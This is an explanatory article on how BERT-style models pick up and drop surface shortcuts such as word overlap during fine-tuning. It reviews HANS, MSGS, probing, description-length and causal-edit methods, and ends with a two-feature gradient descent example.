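# How pretrained language models pick up and drop shortcuts during fine-tuning

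## What a shortcut is and where fine-tuning can go wrong

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model gets its training examples right by using a cue that happens to accompany the correct answer, then makes mistakes on examples where the cue doesn't accompany that answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) give an example from computer vision in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. A network that recognises monkeys well in ordinary pictures may label a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars in its training pictures tended to appear with people. Language models have the same weakness with words. Du, He and colleagues (2022) conclude in their review, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, that shortcut learning has significantly hurt these models' performance on unfamiliar data and on inputs altered to fool them.

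Much of the research concerns masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in hidden words in a text. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on labelled examples of a single task. The model can fit those labels using either a surface cue or the property of grammar or meaning that the task's designers intended. Researchers disagree about whether these models rely on the cue first and switch to the intended property later, and about what causes or prevents the switch.

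### Pretraining and fine-tuning

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the two-stage training method. In the first stage, pretraining, the network reads about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random. It replaces 80% of those with a mask symbol, swaps 10% for a random token and leaves 10% unchanged. The network has to predict the original token at each chosen position, using the words on both sides. The program doesn't mask every chosen token because the mask symbol never appears in later tasks, and a network trained to predict only at mask symbols would be poorly matched to them. In a second exercise, the network judges whether one passage really followed another in the source text. Neither exercise needs human labels.

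Fine-tuning adds one new layer. For a task about pairs of sentences, the program joins the two sentences into one sequence and puts a special classification token at the front. The network turns that token into a vector $C$, and the new layer, a weight matrix $W$ with one row per label, converts the vector into label probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{\top})$$

Training then raises the probability of the correct label by adjusting all the weights, including the pretrained ones. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over each dataset in batches of 32 examples, which takes an hour or less on a single specialised chip.

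Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) trained *RoBERTa* with the same architecture and masked-word task as BERT. They dropped BERT's passage-matching task, chose a new set of words to mask each time a text came up, used much larger batches, and increased the training text from 16 to 160 gigabytes. RoBERTa did better than BERT on every task they compared.

Fine-tuning can go wrong because the loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the labels. If a crude cue and a proper reading of the sentence lead to the same answers on the training set, the loss does not favor the proper reading.

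### Natural language inference and MNLI

Most of the evidence comes from one task, natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The standard training set is MNLI, introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). MNLI draws on ten genres of American English and has 392,702 training pairs. In one neutral pair, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy."

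To create these pairs, Williams and colleagues showed crowdworkers a premise and asked for three new sentences: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The easiest way to write a definitely correct sentence is to reuse the premise's words. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suspect that workers did this to save effort.

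McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise and the label is entailment, but only 261 with the same overlap and a different label. Predicting entailment whenever all the words match is therefore right about 89% of the time. A model that got all 261 exceptions wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy. The exceptions are also weaker evidence against the rule than their number suggests, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care" against "I care"). A model can fit these by adding a simple rule about negation while keeping the overlap rule.

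### The HANS heuristics

To test whether models had learned such rules, McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set, meaning test data on which a model using the shortcut and a model using the intended rule give different answers. The set, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three heuristics, each a narrower version of the one before it.

| Heuristic | A pair where it works | A pair where it fails |
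|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a premise entails any sentence built from its words | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
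| Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

HANS has 10,000 pairs per heuristic, and the heuristic gives the right label for half of them. McCoy and colleagues generated the pairs from sentence templates and chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible. Otherwise, a model could reject "the book read the student" as implausible without parsing it. They also merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single "non-entailment" label, so guessing scores 50%.

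They then fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on MNLI. It scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On the HANS pairs that fit the heuristics, it scored 95% for lexical overlap, 99% for subsequence and 98% for constituent. On the pairs that break them, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%. The six HANS scores average about 55%, close to what guessing would give, but the split between the two groups shows that the model answered "entailment" almost every time.

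McCoy and colleagues tested people on part of HANS to see whether it is simply too hard. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, well below the 92% that earlier work reported for MNLI, so the sentences are somewhat tricky. But unlike BERT, the crowdworkers did about equally well on both labels (75% on entailment, 77% on non-entailment), and three annotators with linguistic training averaged 97%.

BERT made some use of word order, though far too little, so the result does not quite mean that it applies a fixed rule that shared words imply entailment. It got 39% right on one kind of overlap pair, where the premise joins two nouns with "and", and 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. Three older models, which were not pretrained on masked words, scored 2% or less on the overlap pairs that break the heuristic.

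### Syntax the model has and does not use

This failure is puzzling because BERT seems to have learned the relevant grammar during pretraining. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) tested BERT before any fine-tuning by hiding the verb of a sentence and comparing the scores BERT gave to the singular and plural forms. After "the game that the guard hates", for example, the choice might be between "is" and "are". On natural sentences with nouns of the wrong number between subject and verb, BERT scored the right form higher about 97% of the time, and it did as well with four such nouns as with one. It was right 83% of the time on nonsense sentences, where word meanings give little help. Choosing the right form requires at least some ability to tell a verb's subject from its object. Yet the same pretrained model, once fine-tuned on MNLI, scored zero on the HANS pairs that swap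 subject and object.

Probes support the same conclusion. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to see what information they can extract. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) summarises work by Hewitt and Manning, who found a linear transformation of BERT's word vectors under which the distances between words approximate their distances in the sentence's parse tree. The same method failed on their baseline representations. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) cites work that recovers who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy.

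Fine-tuning apparently does not destroy this knowledge. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) found no catastrophic forgetting of linguistic phenomena and found that fine-tuning mainly alters BERT's top layers. There is still reason for caution, because a representation can contain information that the model does not use. According to the survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), BERT's word predictions in some tests stayed the same even when experimenters shuffled the word order or removed subjects and objects.

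Min and colleagues compare two explanations. Under their "Missed Connection Hypothesis", BERT extracts the syntax, but MNLI has too few examples showing that syntax matters for inference. Under their "Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis", the pretrained representations lack some of the syntax. Both can be true for different constructions, and their experiments with added training examples favour the missed connection for most constructions but not for passives. Lovering and colleagues ask why a model would prefer the weaker feature when it could extract either and the training data support both. That question becomes central if the missed connection is the main explanation.

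### Three meanings of "first" and "later"

The claim that models learn the shortcut first and the linguistic rule later can refer to any of three quantities, and much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from confusing them.

One factor is the amount of pretraining. A "later" model is one that saw more text, or took more training steps, before fine-tuning. Comparisons between BERT and RoBERTa test this only roughly, because Liu and colleagues changed several things besides the amount of text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that models trained to predict the next word, rather than a masked one, overfit to longer and longer word sequences as pretraining goes on. It also reports that word frequency, short-sequence statistics and similarity to the context together explain up to 98% of the variance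 in the probabilities these models assign to words. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) found delayed generalisation on five grammatical phenomena. The models, which also predict the next word, handled phrases from their recent training text before they handled comparable phrases they had not seen there. Both results suggest that models learn surface patterns before grammar in pretraining, but neither involves fine-tuning, so they don't show which cue a fine-tuned classifier will rely on.

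The number of fine-tuning steps can also vary while the pretrained model and labelled data stay fixed. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) compared models after one pass over the training data and after six, and concluded that models tend to adopt the overlap heuristic early and abandon it later. They distinguish their work from that of Warstadt and colleagues, who varied the amount of pretraining data.

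The remaining quantity is the size of the fine-tuning set, and increasing it can make a model rely more on a shortcut. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) turned inference into a fill-in-the-blank task that RoBERTa could answer with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Without fine-tuning, it scored 51% on MNLI and 63% on HANS. After fine-tuning on 512 examples per label, it scored 84% on MNLI and 55% on HANS, and its median accuracy fell below 10% on pairs where the word-overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer. The pattern held when they varied the number of passes over the data, so they attributed it to the number of examples rather than the number of training steps.

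Bandel and colleagues say more training weakens the shortcut, while Utama and colleagues say more training data strengthens it. Most of this conflict disappears when we count the exceptions, or pairs that contradict the overlap rule, in each study's training data. Utama and colleagues used 512 examples for each of three labels, or 1,536 pairs. MNLI has 261 exceptions in 392,702 pairs, so a random sample of 1,536 should contain about one. Bandel and colleagues trained on the full set, with all 261 exceptions, for up to six passes. Set size and step count are also easy to confuse in practice, because a larger set takes more updates for the same number of passes. In batches of 32, three passes take 144 updates over 1,536 pairs and nearly 37,000 over all of MNLI.

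In this literature, "unlearning" a shortcut means that a model stops basing its predictions on that shortcut. The term does not refer here to deleting someone's data from a trained model on request.

Bandel and colleagues argue that longer fine-tuning is often enough to make a model drop the shortcut. Lovering and colleagues argue that pretraining largely determines whether this happens, because the easier a feature is to extract from the pretrained model, the less fine-tuning evidence it takes for the model to use it. A third view is that the outcome varies from run to run, and that in some runs the model adopts the shortcut and never drops it.

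## How researchers measure whether a model uses a shortcut

To choose between these views, researchers have to find out which cue a model relies on at a given point in fine-tuning. The shortcut usually gives the right answer on ordinary test data, so accuracy there is little help. Researchers instead test the model on examples where the shortcut and the intended rule disagree, fine-tune it on data that fit both rules equally well, or remove the cue from an input and see whether the prediction changes. These methods all measure behaviour, while probes measure what a model's internal vectors contain.

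### Challenge sets and the HEUR score

Bandel and colleagues reduce a model's results on a challenge set to one number, the HEUR score. They take test pairs with high word overlap, separate the pairs where the overlap heuristic gives the right answer (consistent) from those where it gives the wrong one (inconsistent), and subtract:

$$\mathrm{HEUR} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{consistent}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{inconsistent}}$$

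A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap gets 100% on the consistent pairs and 0% on the inconsistent ones, so its HEUR score is 100. A model that applies the intended rule does about equally well on both, so its score is near 0. Bandel and colleagues computed the score for three tasks, each with its own challenge set.

For natural language inference, the researchers used the lexical-overlap part of HANS. McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They made sure that no pair in the lexical-overlap part also fits the narrower subsequence or constituent heuristic. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. Otherwise a model might fail on "the doctor believed the lawyer saw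 the officer" only because its training data had no examples of "believed" followed by a clause.

The second challenge set, *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), tests paraphrase detection. Models for this task often train on Quora Question Pairs, about 400,000 pairs of questions labelled by whether they mean the same thing. Only about 1,000 of those pairs contain exactly the same words, and 80% of these are paraphrases, so the dataset does little to teach a model to use word order. *PAWS* adds counterexamples, pairs with the same words but different meanings, made by swapping words within a sentence. A program tags each word by part of speech, or as the name of a person, place or organisation. It then refills each position with a word from the same sentence that has the same tag, and a language model picks the most natural result. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can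 a good person become bad?"

Annotators corrected or rejected the ungrammatical sentences. Five annotators then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, and Zhang and colleagues kept the pairs on which at least four agreed. Because swapping words mostly produces sentences with different meanings, they added pairs to the Wikipedia part of PAWS by translating sentences into German and back. Nearly all of these added pairs are true paraphrases. The Quora part, which Bandel and colleagues used, has no such additions, and 31.3% of its 12,665 pairs are paraphrases. BERT scored over 90% on ordinary Quora pairs and 33% on this part of PAWS, roughly what a model would get by calling every pair a paraphrase.

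Bandel and colleagues made the third set, ALSQA, for reading comprehension. They started from SQuAD 2.0, which pairs each question with a passage that may not contain the answer. Crowdworkers took questions that shared few words with their passage and reworded them to share many, without changing the meaning. If a question had no answer, the reworded version had to be unanswerable for the same reason. For example, one passage mentions Chrysler, full-sized cars and the year 1977, but it doesn't contain the answer to "What vehicle category did Chrysler change to in 1977?" A model that relies on overlap will treat the question as answerable. ALSQA has only 365 questions, slightly more than half of them answerable. A HEUR score on it therefore has a standard error of about four points, so a change of one or two points means very little.

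A low HEUR score can also come from guessing. On HANS, the consistent pairs all have the label "entailment" and the inconsistent pairs all have the label "non-entailment". Suppose a model answers "entailment" on a share $p$ of the consistent pairs and a share $q$ of the inconsistent ones. Its two accuracies are $p$ and $1-q$, so

$$\mathrm{HEUR} = p + q - 1$$

A perfect model ($p=1$, $q=0$) and one that guesses at random ($p=q=0.5$) both score 0, so the score measures how readily a model answers "entailment" when words overlap, not how well it separates the two groups.

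A HEUR score is hard to interpret without the accuracies on both consistent and inconsistent pairs. After six passes over MNLI, the smaller BERT in Bandel and colleagues' experiments had a HEUR score of 18.5, far lower than after one pass. But its accuracy was only 62.0% on the consistent pairs and 43.5% on the inconsistent ones, an average of about 53%. It answered "entailment" on 62% of the pairs where that was right and on 56.5% of the pairs where it was wrong. The model had largely stopped following the overlap rule but had not learned a good replacement.

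Challenge sets also cover few constructions. All of HANS comes from 30 templates, and results can differ sharply between them. In McCoy and colleagues' tests, BERT recognized 49% of the time that a premise does not entail the clause after "if", but it never recognized that the premise also does not entail the main clause. For example, "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced". A model's average over templates can rise because it has learned one construction, even if it has not learned syntax more generally.

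### Ambiguous training and disambiguating tests

MNLI contains some exceptions to the overlap rule, which give a model evidence against the shortcut during fine-tuning. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) removes that evidence to test which rule a model learns when the labels support two rules equally. Its dataset, MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set), pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, which gives 20 classification tasks. The linguistic features include whether the main verb ends in "-ing" and whether the sentence contains an adjective. The surface features include the sentence's length and whether it contains the word "the".

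Here are a training pair and a test pair from one task:

| Stage | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing"? | Contains "the"? | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No | 1 |
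| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes | 0 |

During training, a model can get every label right either by finding the main verb or by looking for "the". In the test sentences, the two rules give opposite answers, so the model's predictions show which one it uses. The sentences are odd, but in ways unrelated to either feature, so the oddness should not favour one rule over the other.

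Warstadt and colleagues summarise the test with the linguistic bias score, which is the Matthews correlation between the model's predictions and the linguistic labels. Let $TP$ and $TN$ be the numbers of correct 1s and correct 0s, and $FP$ and $FN$ the numbers of wrong 1s and wrong 0s. Then

$$\mathrm{LBS} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Take 1,000 test sentences, 500 with each label, and a model that makes 100 errors on each side. It has 400 correct 1s, 400 correct 0s and 100 errors of each type, so

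$$\mathrm{LBS} = \frac{400\cdot 400 - 100\cdot 100}{500\cdot 500} = \frac{150{,}000}{250{,}000} = 0.6$$

That model is right 80% of the time. A model scores 1 if it always follows the linguistic rule and -1 if it always follows the surface rule, which gives the wrong answer for every test sentence.

The reversed cue is the main difference from HANS, where the words overlap in every pair and a model that follows the cue still gets half the answers right. The Matthews correlation also penalises guessing in a way that HEUR does not. Computed from the HANS accuracies of the smaller BERT after six passes, it comes to about 0.06, which makes plain how poorly that model separated the two labels. (The accuracies are medians over six runs, so the figure is approximate.)

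A linguistic bias score of 0 can mean that the model is guessing or that it uses each rule about half the time. The average across runs can also be 0 when half the runs score 1 and half score -1, so Warstadt and colleagues plot the whole distribution of scores.

Testing which of two features a model prefers is meaningful only if the model can use both. Warstadt and colleagues therefore first gave each model nine control tasks, one per feature, in which the labels depended on that feature alone. They excluded from the comparison any model that failed the relevant controls. They also dropped some candidate features at this stage. For example, only the fully pretrained RoBERTa could learn to identify sentences containing antonyms, so they could not use that feature to test the other models' preferences.

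Researchers also build the training and test sentences from different templates, and use different words in each set when the task depends on particular words. If the templates were the same, a classifier could score perfectly on new sentences just by recognising the template, even with arbitrary labels. Researchers also test the model on sentences that use the new templates but where the two rules agree. If the model fails on these too, it has trouble with the new templates, and its score when the rules disagree is weak evidence of which rule it uses.

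The ambiguous test gives the lowest score to every model that follows the surface rule, although some may be much closer to switching to the linguistic rule than others. Warstadt and colleagues distinguish these models by inoculation, replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences (10, 30 or 100 in a set of 10,000) with examples on which the two rules disagree, labeled by the linguistic rule. A model that switches at 0.1% has a stronger linguistic bias than one that needs 1%, even if both scored -1 without inoculation. They found that RoBERTa models with more pretraining generally need less inoculation to switch.

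This control makes the tasks less realistic. Each task sets one narrow feature against another in generated sentences, and a single feature, "has an irregular past-tense verb", represents all of morphology. MSGS can show which feature a model favors when the evidence supports both equally, but not how often that happens with real training data.

### Probes

To train a probe, the researcher freezes the model, runs labelled examples through it, collects the vectors from one layer, and fits a classifier (the probe) to predict a chosen property from those vectors. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, probe for the shortcut itself. One probe receives only BERT's vector for a sentence pair and predicts whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. Another predicts whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run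 of the premise's words, and a third whether the hypothesis contains a negative word such as "not" or "never". They use equal numbers of pairs with and without the property, so guessing scores 50% and the cue's frequency in the original data can't affect the result.

A powerful enough probe can reach high accuracy by learning the task from scratch if the vectors preserve the identity of the input words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) showed how large this problem can be. (Its control tasks are unrelated to those in MSGS.) Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so that a probe could learn the tags only by memorising words. They then subtracted accuracy on the random tags from accuracy on the real ones and called the difference selectivity.

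On ELMo, an older pretrained model, a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real tags right and 92.8% of the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe did almost as well on the real tags (97.2%) but much worse on the random ones (71.2%), a selectivity of 26 points. The larger probe's high score is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most common way of restraining probes, did not reliably raise selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did.

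*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random tags in Hewitt and Liang's control task are a strange comparison for real language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best probe for the control task just memorises each word's tag, so the task is easy in a way that language isn't. The objection is fair, but it mainly concerns how to design the control. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels according to a vector's position in the text, because its probes could have exploited position.

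### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. They describe a sender and a receiver who both have the model's vectors, though only the sender has the labels. The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible, and a short message is enough if the vectors make the labels easy to predict.

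Their online coding method works in blocks. The sender transmits the first small block without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label when there are $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to predict the next one. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a label predicted at 90% costs 0.15 bits, one at 50% costs 1 bit, and one at 10% costs 3.3 bits. After each block, both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far. The blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling up to 100% of the data. Write $m$ for the number of labels in the first block, and $q_j$ for the probability that the most recently trained probe gave to the correct value of label $j$. With $n$ labels in all, the total is

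$$L_{\text{online}} = m\log_2 K + \sum_{j=m+1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{q_j}$$

A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well pays for its poor early predictions, even if its final accuracy is excellent. Mendelson and Belinkov express the result as compression, the length of the message without any prediction divided by the length of the online code:

$$C = \frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{online}}} = \frac{n\log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

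The uniform code takes 1,000 bits for 1,000 binary labels. If online coding takes 250 bits, compression is 1,000/250 = 4. Higher compression means the property is easier to extract from the vectors, which is what "extractability" means in this literature.

Voita and Titov tested the measure on Hewitt and Liang's random tags. At ELMo's lowest layer, the random tags took 302,000 bits to transmit and the real tags took 173,000, even though the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Accuracy alone would have wrongly suggested that the vectors encode the random tags better than grammar. At the next layer, the difference in bits was larger, 515,000 against 96,000. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses online coding, updating its probe after every ten examples.

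The absolute compression values may be too high. Mendelson and Belinkov report a compression of 1.4 for a BERT with random weights, although the probe identified overlapping pairs only 59.7% of the time. A probe that weak should have a compression close to 1. If one code length was measured in bits and the other in natural-log units, a probe that had learned nothing would score about 1.44 ($1/\ln 2$). This error would scale every model's score by the same factor, so comparisons between their models would still hold.

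Description length also doesn't fix the biggest limitation of probing, which is that the model may not use the information that a probe finds in its vectors to produce its answers. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports a substantial mismatch between the syntax that probes recover from language models and the same models' performance on tests of syntax.

### Probing without labels

Contrast-consistent search, a method devised by Burns and colleagues, tries to stop the probe from learning the task by withholding the labels. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, apply it to BERT. They turn each sentence pair into a question about whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, and write it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Exactly one version is true. The search looks for a linear projection of BERT's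 vectors that gives the two versions opposite truth values. If $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities of truth that the probe assigns to the two versions, it minimises

$$\left(p_{\text{yes}} - (1 - p_{\text{no}})\right)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything, which would also meet that condition. Neither term uses the correct answers, which the researchers need only to score the result afterwards. The method's weakness is that other properties besides truth also flip between the two versions. A projection that tracks whether the model is about to answer "entailment" would satisfy the formula just as well.

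Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux fine-tuned the larger BERT on 16,000 MNLI examples and compared three measurements on HANS. The model's answers and contrast-consistent search were both close to chance, while a supervised probe on the second-to-last layer reached 72%. They conclude that the model retains relevant information that its answers do not reflect.

That is plausible, though 72% probably overstates how much the model retains. The supervised probe was trained on labelled HANS pairs, and HANS has so few templates that the probe could partly learn which label goes with each. The same kind of probe scored 61% on BERT before any fine-tuning. Contrast-consistent search reached 62% on a BERT fine-tuned on a mixture of MNLI and HANS, so it can do better than chance on HANS. Its failure on the model fine-tuned only on MNLI is therefore some evidence that this model doesn't represent the right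 answers in an easily accessible form.

### Changing the cue and watching the prediction

A causal test alters the suspected cue, keeps the correct answer the same, and checks whether the model's prediction changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this for BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes each as a short piece of code, such as a test for whether the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. *UNMASK* keeps the patterns that reliably accompany one label. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label.

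Next comes the edit. GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears and the logical relation between the sentences stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the relation has survived. Ravuru and Srivastava then compute the change in the probability of the associated label $y$:

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid \text{edited}) - p(y \mid \text{original})$$

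If removing the shared words lowers the probability of "entailment" from 0.80 to 0.65, the change in probability, $\Delta p$, is -0.15. In this test, a cue counts as used if the average drop exceeds 3 percentage points and is statistically significant.

BERT used nine of the ten cues the researchers tested and RoBERTa used six, with the same results in all three training runs. When the premise and hypothesis shared more than two words, removing that overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 15 points on average. The researchers also checked the method on sentiment classification, where words like "excellent" predict the label because they express sentiment. Replacing these words while preserving the sentiment had almost no effect, and the method correctly detected no shortcuts.

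The cue with the strongest statistical link to a label was a word like "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of contradiction were ten times higher with this pattern than without it, yet neither model passed the test for using it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that models don't always exploit strong correlations in the data. The general point is right, but this cue is weak evidence for it. Removing the cue lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, more than removing either of two cues that BERT was judged to use. The drop was not statistically significant, but the cue appears in only 1% of contradiction pairs, so the experiment may have had too few examples to detect the effect.

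Edits are also imprecise. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. An edit that removes word overlap also changes other things about the sentence, and when several cues occur together, the program removes them all. The measured drop is therefore an upper limit on what any one cue contributes. The method can find only patterns that someone can write as a simple rule about the text.

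Researchers can also intervene inside the network. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) studied how misleading cues in physics problems lower the confidence of Qwen, a next-word prediction model. Disabling four attention heads (components that move information between words) in one layer more than reversed the drop and left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged. The same heads also mattered for a second type of cue, but linear probes found almost perpendicular directions for the two cues, with a cosine of 0.018. Researchers using only the probes would probably have concluded that the model handled the two cues separately.

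### Measuring behaviour and representation at each checkpoint

To test whether a model drops a shortcut during fine-tuning, researchers have to repeat these measurements on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. A falling HEUR score between two checkpoints could mean that the model no longer represents word overlap, that it still represents overlap but does not use it, or that it has started to guess. Researchers can detect guessing from the two challenge-set accuracies, but only a probe can help them distinguish between the other two possibilities.

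A probe alone is also incomplete evidence of whether a model uses a shortcut. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux fine-tuned BERT on progressively larger samples of MNLI. The supervised probe's accuracy on HANS rose to 68% at 100 examples, dropped sharply between 1,000 and 8,000, and reached 72% at 16,000, while the model's own answers on HANS barely improved. The researchers could not fully explain the drop, which was smaller one layer higher. Someone who looked only at the probe, or only at one layer, could have concluded that BERT lost and regained the right rule, but its answers do not support that conclusion.

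In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) took both kinds of measurement while fine-tuning two small next-word models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. In one experiment, positive film reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". In another, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. After every 10% of training, Singh fitted one probe for the sentiment and another for the cue at every layer, and measured the cosine between the two probes' directions. The idea is that a cue does harm when its direction lines up with the direction the model uses for the task.

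The speaker prefix was easy to read from the vectors, but its direction was almost perpendicular to the sentiment direction, and Singh describes the damage as comparatively mild. That is reasonable for Gemma, which was still 84% accurate on reviews without prefixes after training on data in which 99% had them. Llama's results conflict with the theory, because it did 30 points worse without the prefix than with it in the most biased setting, despite a cosine below 0.01. So a near-zero cosine does not show that a model ignores a cue. It's also hard to know how stable any of these numbers are with only one random seed.

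Researchers have to train a new probe at every checkpoint, with the same design and amount of data, because fine-tuning changes the vectors and an old probe can fail even when the information is still there. If the new probe finds the cue easily but editing the cue no longer changes the predictions, the model has stopped using the shortcut but still encodes the cue. If the probe finds nothing but edits still change the predictions, the probe has missed information the model uses to detect the cue. The two measurements can also move in opposite directions. Mendelson and Belinkov found that training methods that made BERT rely less on overlap also made overlap easier to extract from its vectors.

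## Why fine-tuning learns shortcuts first

Fine-tuning adjusts a network's weights by gradient descent, which changes each weight according to how much the change would reduce the loss at that moment. A large cue that is usually right reduces the loss quickly, so its weight grows quickly, even if another feature would do better in the end. A classifier with two features is enough to show this, and how the other feature can later catch up with the shortcut.

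### A classifier with two features

Suppose every example has a label $y$, either +1 or -1, and two features. The core feature always equals $y$. The shortcut equals $3y$ on 90% of the examples and $-3y$ on the other 10%, the counterexamples. So the shortcut is less reliable than the core feature but three times as large. The 90% is close to the figure for MNLI, where 89% of the pairs with complete word overlap are entailments. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) analyses a general version of this example, with a shortcut of any size and any share of counterexamples up to half.

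The model multiplies the shortcut by a weight $w_s$ and the core feature by a weight $w_c$, adds the two results to get a score $f$, and predicts the sign of $f$. Its loss on one example is $\ln(1+e^{-yf})$. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{dw_s}{dt} = \text{mean of } (y\,s\,q), \qquad \frac{dw_c}{dt} = \text{mean of } (y\,c\,q), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{yf}}$$

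Here $s$ and $c$ are the values of the two features, and $q$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label. When the model already classifies an example correctly and confidently, $q$ is near 0, so the example hardly affects the weights.

At the start both weights are zero and $q$ is 0.5 for every example, so

$$\frac{dw_s}{dt} = 0.5\,(0.9\cdot 3 - 0.1\cdot 3) = 1.2, \qquad \frac{dw_c}{dt} = 0.5\cdot 1 = 0.5$$

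The shortcut's weight grows more than twice as fast as the core feature's. Its values are also three times as large, so at first it contributes about seven times as much to the score, and the model gets every counterexample wrong from the first step.

The balance changes once the model fits the 90%. Their $q$ falls towards 0 while $q$ on the counterexamples rises towards 1, so the counterexamples supply more and more of the push. In the limit they would move the shortcut's weight at $0.1\cdot(-3) = -0.3$ and the core's at $0.1\cdot 1 = +0.1$. The shortcut's actual decline is much slower than that, because when its weight shrinks, the model becomes less certain about the ordinary examples and they push the weight back up. Stepping the equations forward in time gives these values:

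| Time | Shortcut's contribution to the score ($3w_s$) | Core's contribution ($w_c$) | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | Wrong |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | Wrong |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | On the boundary |
| 100 | 1.1 | 4.0 | Right |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 11.0 | Right |

On a counterexample, the shortcut's and the core feature's contributions have opposite signs, so the model is right only if the core feature's contribution is larger. The shortcut's weight peaks at about time 3, but the model doesn't start getting counterexamples right until about time 10.

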